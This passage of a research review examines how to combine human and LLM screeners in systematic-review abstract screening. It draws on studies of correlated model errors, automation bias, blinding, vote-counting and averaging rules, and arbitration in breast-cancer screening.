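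The missing checks have less effect on the comparison between pairs. A hidden record adds one joint miss to every pair of the four screeners, so the assistants and GPT-5.4 would still have 14 more joint misses than the two human screeners. The second GPT-5.4 run was not among the four, so it could have kept some of the hidden records. It would have had to keep at least 20 of them for the assistants and GPT-5.4 to have as many joint misses as the two GPT-5.4 runs. That is unlikely, because the second run kept only 55 records that the first had excluded, and 15 of those are already counted as eligible.

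### Shared LLM errors on other tasks

Studies of other tasks, with many more models and questions, also find that LLMs make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

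This measure is not useful for screening, because two screeners who wrongly exclude the same record have given the same wrong answer, so the rate would always be 100%. A review team needs to know how often both screeners are wrong at once, which the 60% figure does not measure.

Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to screening, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. In a simulation based on these ratings, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. An applicant who received no interview is like a record that every screener in a parallel group excluded. With 20 firms choosing at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% received none. This figure includes unsuitable applicants, so it measures how similar the models' choices were, not how many good applicants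 they all missed.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models are wrong together. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference standard for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, similar to the values for the LLM pairs in the Cochrane experiment.

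The correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the possible answers or made the models' output more random. It rose to 0.46 when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Using models from different developers made little difference either, and the three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies. In Littlewood and colleagues' terms, these differences in how the answers were produced did not lead to different failures.

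Kohli also tested whether the models were simply making mistakes on the items that people found difficult. Grouping the items by how much the 100 people disagreed explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent models, or 14% with finer groups. Many of the items that the models got wrong were therefore not especially contentious among people. The models shared a tendency to report contradictions where there were none, which accounted for about half of the wrong answers on the 51 items that every model got wrong.

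This gives some reason to pair an LLM with a person, since they may differ more in what they find difficult than two LLMs do. The gaze review offers mixed support, because GPT-5.4 shared few misses with the lead reviewer but many with the assistants. Sentence comparison is also a different task from screening, and Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement.

The "two effective votes" in Kohli's title is an estimate of how many independent judges would perform as well as Kohli's nine when their answers are averaged or put to a vote. It should not be applied to a parallel pair, because a majority vote fails when most judges are wrong, while the OR rule misses an eligible record only when all of them are wrong. Kohli's correlations also combine every type of error, but the sensitivity of a parallel pair depends only on errors among eligible records.

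### Accuracy or diversity?

A team choosing a second LLM may have to decide between a more accurate model and one that makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this choice with 15 openly available models that judged whether claims were true. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", they found that two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. The expected rate would have been 9.3% if the models' errors were independent, and correlation accounted for the other 4.0 percentage points.

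They also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to judge the claims from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate of shared errors varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing a model from another family is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the shared errors of the actual pair.

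These percentages may not hold for screening. Accepting a false claim is more like including an ineligible record than missing an eligible one, and two screeners can overlap heavily in one kind of error but not in the other. The relative importance of accuracy and correlation also depends on how accurate the models are. If their errors were independent, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be expected to miss only about 5 of the same records, rather than 17, so correlation matters much more here than in the results of Gorbett and colleagues.

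In the Cochrane experiment, a less accurate model was almost as useful as a partner for GPT-4o. On their own, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 66 eligible records and Claude missed 48. But when each was paired with GPT-4o in parallel, the pair with Gemini missed 18 records and the pair with Claude missed 17, because GPT-4o also missed a smaller share of the records Gemini missed. A team that compared only the two models' individual sensitivities would have expected a much larger difference.

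## What happens when one screener sees the other's answer

Two screeners can miss the same records even when they work separately. Seeing the other's answer adds another reason for shared misses, because a person who has read a model's answer may answer differently than they would have alone. Some screening programs show the model's answer by design. In *AISysRev* (2025), a tool for screening abstracts with LLMs, the model only makes suggestions and a person makes every decision.

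The limits on AND and OR still hold for the answers the two screeners record, so a parallel pair (OR) can't be less sensitive than the model, but it can be less sensitive than the reviewer working alone. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10 of 100 eligible records and a model misses 30. If neither sees the other's answers, OR misses at most 10. If the reviewer reads the model's answers first and copies them all, OR misses 30. Under AND, a reviewer who copies the model's decisions to include records removes none of its false positives.

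Evaluations usually avoid this problem by hiding each screener's answer from the other. For *ReviewPilot* (2026), two annotators per topic labelled 87 biomedical and 90 computing records without seeing the tool's output. This is the right way to compare a tool with people, but it can't show how the annotators would decide if they saw the output. The human-LLM pairs in the Cochrane experiment have the same limitation.

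Some workflows reveal a screener's answer without displaying it. Someone who checks the records that a model has excluded knows its verdict on each one, so the order of work can change which records the OR rule keeps. A list sorted by predicted relevance gives a similar hint. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* includes this "rank-order bias" among reviewers' concerns. A team could hide the model's verdicts by shuffling in some records that the model included.

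### Two models of a reader with a computer aid

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) worked out the mathematics for breast screening in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. Software marks suspicious areas on a copy of the mammogram, and a human reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The marks, called prompts, should only show the reader where to look. The equations below cover missed cancers.

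In the "parallel detection" model, the reader examines the films alone, then looks at the prompts and gives any new area the same attention as the areas they noticed themselves. A cancer can slip through in two ways. Either the reader and the software both overlook it, or at least one of them picks it up and the reader then judges it harmless. If all these failures are independent,

P(miss) = *m* × *h* + *k* × (1 − *m* × *h*)

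where *m* is the probability that the software fails to mark the cancer, *h* the probability that the reader overlooks it, and *k* the probability that the reader misjudges a cancer they have examined. With values of 10%, 20% and 5%, the pair misses 6.9% of cancers. Only the detection step follows the OR rule. The reader classifies alone, so even perfect software would leave 5% of cancers missed.

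Strigini and colleagues doubt that people read this way. Noticing and judging may not be separate mental steps, which makes *h* and *k* hard to measure. A reader may also judge an area differently if the software found it. The model fits abstract screening even less well, because an LLM's "exclude" is already a judgement on the whole record.

Their "sequential operation" model drops these assumptions. The name means that the reader works with the machine's output in view, and has nothing to do with the AND rule. The reader's decision is final, and their miss rate may depend on whether the machine failed:

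P(miss) = P(reader misses | machine succeeds) + *m* × *t*

Here *t* is the reader's miss rate when the machine fails minus their miss rate when it succeeds. It is 0 if the reader does equally well in both cases, and 1 if the reader is right exactly when the machine is. The first term is a minimum that improving the machine cannot lower unless the reader also changes.

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures of a realistic size.

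| Cancers | Share of all cancers | Machine fails | Reader misses if machine succeeds | Reader misses if machine fails | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 0.04 |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% | 0.50 |

The reader misses 18.9% of cancers overall. If developers cut the machine's failures on easy cancers to a tenth, the reader would still miss 18.7%, because the reader hardly depends on the machine for those. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are one-ninth as common, would lower the miss rate to 17.1%. If the machine never failed, the reader would still miss 16.6%.

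### A better machine and a less careful reader

These calculations assume that the reader reacts to the new machine as they did to the old one. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may unconsciously become less attentive as a machine improves. The next table uses invented numbers to apply their model to a reviewer who sees an LLM's verdicts on 100 eligible records.

| | Original LLM | Better LLM, same reliance | Better LLM, more reliance |
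|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible records the LLM includes | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Of these, the reviewer excludes | 8 (10%) | 9 (10%) | 9 (10%) |
| Eligible records the LLM excludes | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, the reviewer also excludes | 8 (40%) | 4 (40%) | 7 (70%) |
| Missed if the reviewer decides | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| Missed under OR | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The better LLM makes half as many misses. If the reviewer kept checking its exclusions as carefully as before, total misses would fall from 16 to 13. But the reviewer now accepts 70% of its wrong exclusions instead of 40%, so the total stays at 16. If the reviewer accepted more than 70%, total misses would be higher with the better LLM. Under OR, misses fall only from 8 to 7, when they could have halved. Trusting the LLM more can also help, because the reviewer may overrule fewer of its correct includes. If the reviewer overruled 5% of them instead of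 10%, total misses would be between 11 and 12.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua formally modeled this effect and tested the model on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Recruiters given better AI recommendations assessed applications less accurately than those given worse ones, who put in more effort and spent more time on each résumé.

Strigini and colleagues also suggest that readers might not adapt, because cancers are rare and the machine misses so few that readers may never notice when a new version misses fewer. A reviewer screening abstracts gets even less feedback, because nobody tells them which exclusions were wrong. Their trust may depend more on the model's reputation than on its performance in that review.

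### Experiments with abstracts and mammograms

The most direct evidence on abstract screening comes from the preregistered experiments in *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). The 977 participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Everyone judged some abstracts with a prestigious journal's name attached, some with a less prestigious one and some with none.

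The AI's appraisal strongly and consistently influenced decisions in all three groups. The journal's name mattered much less, mainly by leading participants to wrongly include irrelevant abstracts more often when the journal was prestigious. The AI's influence makes both rules less effective. Under OR, a reviewer swayed by the model's disapprovals recovers fewer of the relevant papers it missed. Under AND, a reviewer swayed by its recommendations removes fewer of its false positives. Real models give a mixture of verdicts, though, and a reviewer who catches a few obvious mistakes may become more sceptical.

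Mammography experiments give an idea of how large such effects can be. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged 60 cases with prompts from detection software, and 19 others judged the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers chose many that the software had missed, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong area.

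| | Cancers recalled with prompts | Cancers recalled without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Software marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Software marked only the wrong area | 53% | 66% |
| Software marked nothing | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

Readers seem to have taken the absence of prompts as a sign that the case was normal. That was reasonable, because they had all used the same software in an earlier trial, where it missed at most about a third of the cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds.

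The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with prompts was somewhat stricter throughout. It also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and had a slightly higher specificity (90% against 86%), although neither difference was statistically significant. Qualifications are unlikely to explain this, because the group with prompts had 12 radiologists and the other had six.

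These results also show why *t* measures more than influence. With prompts, readers missed 79% of the unmarked cancers and 19% of the correctly marked ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. But the gap was 44 points among readers who saw no prompts, so most of it arose because some cancers were difficult for both people and software.

In the earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without prompts, and the prompts made no significant difference to overall sensitivity. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data by reader skill and case difficulty and found effects in opposite directions. Prompts raised the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. They lowered the six most skilled readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers, only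 four of which the software had correctly marked, by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The researchers chose the cut-offs for skill and difficulty after seeing the data, so the result needs confirmation. It is still worrying for parallel pairs, because an expert is most useful as a partner on the hard records that the model misses, and the experts lost the most sensitivity on cases of that kind.

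*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Part of each gap arose because correct suggestions helped, so these figures do not measure how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with reading alone.

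*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite evidence against them, and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work. Automation bias may therefore be less of a concern for a team of specialists than for one that gives its abstracts to students.

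Advice may also make screeners less willing to say they are unsure. Participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) were less likely to suspend judgement when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing to override the AI, but they still suspended judgement less often than without advice. In screening programs where a "maybe" counts towards keeping a record, fewer "maybe" votes could mean more missed studies.

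### The case for showing the answer

Wang and colleagues found that human reviewers were wrong in 10.76% of 329,332 screening decisions, with rates between 5.76% and 21.11% depending on the clinical area and type of question. Seeing the other screener's answer could prompt a tired reviewer to reread an abstract, and it may also save time. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites earlier research that found people decide faster and feel more confident when they see the AI's recommendation first.

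Breast screening offers encouraging evidence from routine practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme with more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. The software labelled cases it classified as normal with high confidence and raised a "safety net" warning for those it classified as suspicious with high confidence, but showed no prediction when its confidence was low. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* reports that among the 260,739 women whose readings had AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, 17.6% more than in the control group, and recalled a smaller share of women. The comparison was not randomized. It also measured the benefit of AI support as a whole, so it can't show whether the same software would have done better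 if its answers had been hidden until the radiologists had given theirs.

To justify showing reviewers the model's verdicts during abstract screening, researchers would need to randomly assign reviewers to see them or not, then count both the eligible records in the final selection and the hours spent. Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, ran a randomized user study of this general type on judging the risk of bias in trials, and measured the time saved. Screening researchers should also compare showing the verdict with having the same person and model answer separately and combining their answers by OR, because outperforming an unaided person is a much easier test.

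Such a study would also need many eligible records that the model excludes, because reviewers who rely on the model may wrongly exclude them too. A model with 95% sensitivity misses, on average, one eligible record in a review with 20, so researchers would need about 100 such reviews to collect 100 missed records. They could select these records deliberately, as Alberdi and colleagues did, but reviewers might then notice the errors and change how much they trust the model.

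### Judging first and seeing the answer afterwards

A reviewer can instead record an answer before seeing the other screener's, which is known as blinding. The largest comparisons come from breast screening, and all involve two human readers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read blind by two readers. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found 82 more. To find those 82, the second reader recalled 612 more women, so 13% of the women in this extra group had cancer, compared with 21% of those the first reader recalled.

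*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who were blinded to it, in the screening of 1.12 million women in England. For women attending their first screen, second readers agreed with 74.7% of the first reader's recalls when they could see the decision and 69.8% when they could not. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader recalled her in 2.3% of cases, with or without blinding. The centres settled disagreements by a further decision, and overall sensitivity was about the same with and without blinding (82.4% and 82.6%).

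Under OR, the second reader's answer matters only for women whom the first did not recall. The English figures therefore suggest that blinding would make little difference to a parallel pair. However, a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, cited by Cooper and colleagues, found a large difference in a programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Sensitivity was 75.5% without blinding and 83.1% with it, while false-positive recalls were 2.2% of women without blinding and 2.6% with it. The two results are hard to reconcile. The English study was observational, and centres that used blinding may have differed in other ways, since their first readers also recalled fewer women. The Dutch study used the OR rule, so it is more relevant to parallel screening.

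A "no recall" had a weak effect in England, possibly because first readers gave it to about 95% of women and it therefore carried little information. The prompting software marked most cases, so the absence of a mark was more informative. If this explanation is right, an LLM that rarely excludes anything may be especially persuasive when it does.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's answers before or after recording their own. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The first group reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, against 65% in the second. On the findings with the most reliable reference standard, the first group was more accurate when the AI was right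 (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall accuracy was almost equal, at 91% and 90%, and so was the average time per image, at about 190 seconds.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about one in 20 of those that conflicted with the AI's. Showing them the AI's answer afterwards therefore kept their judgments independent but corrected few of their misses. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* found in a deepfake-detection experiment that AI advice improved performance by the same amount whether people saw it during or after their first evaluation, so the order may not matter for every task.

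Telling screeners to look at the record first is probably not enough. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine the films before the prompts, but they did not have to commit to an answer in between. Recording an answer both before and after the advice, as in the experiments of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), also lets researchers measure how often advice changes a decision, and in which direction.

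A review team that records blind answers can combine them with OR without relying on anyone to change their mind. If it then shows reviewers the model's verdicts, it can let them change "exclude" to "include" but not the reverse. The final selection will contain every eligible record the reviewers found before seeing the model's verdicts, plus any they restored afterwards.

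## Thresholds, votes and adjudication as alternatives to a fixed rule

When two screeners disagree about a record, an OR rule always keeps it and an AND rule always drops it. A team can often do better by considering which screener voted to include the record, how strongly, or a third person's judgment.

### Ranking the four answer patterns

Two yes/no screeners can produce four patterns of answers. A pattern's likelihood ratio is the share of eligible records that show it divided by the share of ineligible records that do. The table gives these ratios for the earlier example of 1,000 records.

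| First screener | Second screener | Eligible | Ineligible | Likelihood ratio | Ineligible records per eligible one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| include | include | 13 | 19 | 33.5 | 1.5 |
| exclude | include | 2 | 30 | 3.3 | 15 |
| include | exclude | 3 | 79 | 1.9 | 26 |
| exclude | exclude | 2 | 852 | 0.12 | 426 |

A team that accepts patterns from the top down starts with AND, then uses the second screener's decisions alone, then OR, and finally keeps every record. Using the first screener alone is not one of these steps, because it means accepting the third row, which has 26 ineligible records per eligible one, while rejecting the second, which has only 15.

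The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that ranking records by likelihood ratio finds as many eligible records as possible for a given number of false positives. *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar, 2007) uses the lemma to derive the best rule for combining yes/no classifiers. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) defines the ranking generally enough to cover data with only a few possible values, such as these four patterns.

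The physics paper *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016) explains the result geometrically. On an ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, each pattern adds a straight segment whose slope is its likelihood ratio. The curve is highest when the segments run from steepest to shallowest.

Each of the four patterns can be kept or dropped, which gives 16 possible rules. Only five of these follow the ranking, including the rule that keeps nothing. If a team can read more records than one of these five rules keeps but fewer than the next one does, it can add a random part of the next pattern.

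If the screeners are conditionally independent and both better than chance, records that both include always rank as most likely to be eligible, and records that neither includes rank as least likely. The order of the two split votes depends on each screener's diagnostic odds ratio, which is the likelihood ratio of an "include" divided by that of an "exclude". This ratio is 36 for the first screener and 57 for the second, so a record that only the second includes ranks above one that only the first includes, even though the second has lower sensitivity.

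### When dependence changes the order

In the earlier counterexample on precision, the screeners shared all their false positives and disagreed only about eligible records. The best order there starts with the records they disagreed on, so AND is not one of the steps.

More generally, "both include" ranks below "only the first includes" whenever AND is less precise than the first screener alone.

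OR can also be worse than a single screener. In the Cochrane experiment, GPT-3.5 had already found every eligible record, so combining it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet added no eligible records, just a few dozen false positives. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which two tests always contradict each other. OR then keeps everything and AND keeps nothing, so the only useful options are to use one test or the other alone.

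A team needs labelled records to establish the order, and small counts make that order unreliable. If the second row of the table had one eligible record instead of two, its figure per eligible record would rise from 15 to 30, and it would rank below the third row.

### The price of an extra eligible record

The last column of the table can be read as a price, the number of ineligible records a team must accept for each eligible one. With a prevalence of π and a likelihood ratio of LR,

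price = (1 − π) / (π × LR)

The tables in Sanghera and colleagues' paper are detailed enough to calculate these trade-offs for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all 119,695 records.

| Pattern | Eligible | Ineligible (approximate) | Likelihood ratio | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both include | 214 | 1,700 | 55 | 8 |
| Only Claude includes | 9 | 400 | 10 | 44 |
| Only GPT-4o includes | 31 | 4,430 | 3 | 143 |
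| Neither includes | 17 | 112,890 | 0.07 | 6,640 |

The estimate of 400 extra false positives is sensitive to rounding because it is a small difference between large numbers. GPT-4o's specificity is 0.949 and the parallel pair's is 0.9453, which implies about 440 extra false positives. But GPT-4o's figure has only three decimals, so the true number could be anywhere from about 375 to 505. Claude's precision gives a tighter estimate. Claude found 223 eligible records with a precision of 9.6%, which implies about 2,100 false positives, and it shared about 1,700 of these with GPT-4o. Adding Claude therefore produced about 400 more false positives, give or take 15.

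The ranking also shows that GPT-4o alone was a poor choice. It found 245 eligible records with about 6,140 false positives. If a team instead accepted everything Claude included, plus a random 71% of the records that only GPT-4o included, it would on average find the same number of eligible records with about 900 fewer false positives.

To find the last 17 eligible records, a team could switch to GPT-3.5 and Claude in parallel. That pair had about 69,390 false positives, about 62,850 more than GPT-4o and Claude, give or take about a dozen from rounding. That is about 3,700 more false positives for each of the 17 records. At seven minutes per full text, one reader would spend about five hours for each record that Claude added to GPT-4o, and about 430 hours for each of the last 17. These are averages over 23 reviews, and the reading time per record in a single review could be very different.

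### Adding a screener or making one more lenient

Instead of adding a second screener, a team can lower the first one's threshold for inclusion. This brings in records that the screener rated less likely to be eligible, so the team usually has to review more and more records to find each further eligible one. A second screener adds information only to the extent that it assesses records differently from the first.

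In the Cochrane experiment, Claude missed far fewer eligible records with the more lenient "extreme" prompt. The article does not report how many false positives that prompt produced, so the experiment does not show which option requires less work.

A breast screening study allows a rough comparison. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and software scored it from 1 to 10. A consensus meeting discussed every woman whose mammogram either radiologist had flagged or the software had scored 10.

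| | Women flagged | Cancers among them | Cancer-free women flagged per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1,223 | 102 | – |
| Software with a looser cut-off | 1,759 | 107 | 106 |
| Software plus one average radiologist (OR) | 1,848 | 110 | 77 |

Adding a radiologist looks more efficient than loosening the cut-off, but the comparison is biased against the looser cut-off. The looser cut-off also flagged masses with a score of 9, and nobody investigated these if neither radiologist had flagged them. Two undetected cancers among the women with uninvestigated masses would be enough to remove the difference. Other biases favour the looser cut-off, because Lehnen and colleagues chose it after seeing the results and it no longer flagged some calcifications that had turned out to be harmless.

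In the same study, adding the software to both radiologists raised the number of cancers detected from 105 to 115, cases sent to the consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls from 689 to 838. Each extra cancer detected therefore came with about 85 more discussions of cancer-free women but only about 14 more false recalls, because the meeting dismissed most of the software's false positives.

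### Counting votes

With three or more screeners, a team can set how many "include" votes a record needs. Requiring one vote is the OR rule, requiring a vote from everyone is the AND rule, and requiring a majority falls between the two. The table assumes three independent screeners, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Votes needed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
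| 1 of 3 (OR) | 99.2% | 72.9% |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 (AND) | 51.2% | 99.9% |

A majority vote does better than a single screener on both measures, which neither OR nor AND can do. Shared errors shrink this advantage, and it would disappear if all three screeners always gave the same answer.

Giving screeners equal votes discards information when they differ in leniency. On the full set in the Cochrane experiment, an "include" from Claude had a likelihood ratio of about 47, compared with 1.7 for one from GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5's "exclude" votes were never wrong. If screeners are independent, the right way to combine their votes is to multiply the likelihood ratios of their answers and keep the records with the highest products.

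### Averaging scores

Many models can give a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose two screeners score records from 0 to 100 and would each include anything above 50. The OR rule keeps a record if its higher score is above 50, and the AND rule keeps it only if its lower score is. Averaging the two scores is a compromise, and the team can set the threshold for the average anywhere instead of choosing between a few fixed options.

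Scores can also distinguish records that look identical as yes/no answers. With a threshold of 50, two screeners would both exclude a record they each scored 45 and a record they each scored 2, but lowering the threshold to 40 recovers only the first. Averaging scores and using a lower threshold can therefore recover some relevant records that both screeners narrowly excluded. At a threshold of 50, however, averaging can lose a record that OR would keep, since scores of 90 and 0 average 45.

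Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026), in *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*, compared averaging with more elaborate methods on 28 medical reviews containing 66,622 records. They used three small, inexpensive models: GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model answered a question about every inclusion criterion, and a separate language model turned the answers into scores, which determined the order of the records. The researchers tested four ways of combining the models:

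- averaging the three models' scores;
- debate, in which each model saw the others' answers and reasons and could change its own, followed by averaging;
- a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, choosing the best answer;
- the same stronger model grading the answers, with the grades used as weights in an average.

The table shows the work saved when a team reads down the ranked list until it has found 95% of the eligible records. Work saved is the share of records left unread, minus the 5% that a random order would save.

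| | Work saved, 8 reviews of diagnostic tests | Work saved, 20 reviews of treatments | Cost for all 28 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 53% | 48% | $13 |
| Averaged scores | 68% | 61% | $111 |
| Debate, then averaged scores | 58% | 59% | $526 |
| Stronger model chooses | 55% | 52% | $1,613 |
| Stronger model weights the scores | 59% | 53% | $1,613 |

Plain averaging saved the most work in both groups and cost far less than the other combinations. Debate helped Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest model, the most, raising its saving on the treatment reviews from 43% to 60%. But debate also made the three models' rankings much more alike, so averaging them afterwards gained little. Independence is lost in the same way when a person sees a model's answer before judging.

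The stronger model may itself have been biased. It rated Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is from the same model family, as the best of the three in about half of all cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also the strongest single model overall, so the preference may have been partly justified.

Savings varied widely between reviews, with a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points for averaging. The savings also depend on the team knowing when it has reached 95%, which it cannot know while most of the list is unread.

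### Adjudicating split votes

If *g* is the share of eligible split records that an adjudicator keeps, the combined sensitivity is

Se = Se(AND) + *g* × [Se(OR) − Se(AND)]

In the example of 1,000 records, AND has a sensitivity of 65% and OR 90%. If an adjudicator keeps four of the five eligible records on which the screeners split, sensitivity is 85%, but if the adjudicator keeps only one, it is 70%. In the second case, a team that thinks of its two screeners as a parallel pair gets something close to AND. If the adjudicator judges the split records exactly as they would have as a third screener, the result is the same as a two-out-of-three vote.

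Adjudication can still be worthwhile. GPT-4o and Claude disagreed on 40 eligible records and about 4,830 ineligible ones. If a person with the average accuracy of a single reviewer in the Cochrane Crowd trial adjudicated these records from their abstracts, it would take about 73 hours, save one reader about 450 hours of full-text reading, and lose about five of the 40 eligible records. The loss would probably be larger in practice, because records on which two screeners disagree tend to be harder than average. A team that cannot accept that loss can send these records straight to full text, where the adjudicator has more information.

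### Arbitration in NHS breast screening

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on adjudication between a person and an AI system. The researchers used mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres of the NHS screening programme, of which 45,602 remained after exclusions. Two people had originally read each mammogram. The researchers compared this pair with the original first reader paired with an AI system from Google.

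In breast screening, adjudication is called arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall, even if both agreed. Across both pairs, 8,732 cases needed arbitration. For the study, 22 experienced readers, working two at a time, made new decisions on these cases. They looked at the current mammograms and any earlier ones before seeing the previous opinions, including the areas the AI had marked.

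The researchers counted all 723 cancers diagnosed within 39 months. These included cancers found at the original screening, "interval" cancers (which caused symptoms before the next screening), and cancers found at the next screening three years later. The columns for results before arbitration show the OR rule, because a recall by either reader counted.

| | Human pair, OR | Human pair, after arbitration | Person and AI, OR | Person and AI, after arbitration |
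|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 723 cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Found at original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Under the OR rule, which recalls a woman if either reader does, the person and the AI recalled 473 women with cancer, 70 more than the two human readers. After arbitration, the person and the AI recalled 356 and the two human readers 347, a difference of only nine. Almost all of the AI's advantage under OR had been in cancers that the original screening missed. The person or the AI had recalled 124 women with these interval and next-round cancers, but only 31 of them were still recalled after arbitration.

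Arbitration also prevented many unnecessary recalls. The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls and 93 of its correct ones, or about 25 false recalls for each correct one. Of the cancers in those 93 cases, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening.

The AI may have flagged some of the 93 women correctly by luck. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong place. In 24 it had marked only the right place, and arbitrators still rejected the prompt. Earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, may have persuaded them that nothing had changed. Of the 93 women, 75% had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI group. Limited trust in the AI may also have contributed. Of the 21 readers who answered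 a survey at the end, 15 "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest option of five.

Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI was no worse than using two people, within a margin of five percentage points. The AI halved initial readings but raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the researchers estimate that reading time would fall by 40%, although their published counts give about 34%. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) warn that replacing a second reader may simply shift the work to arbitration.

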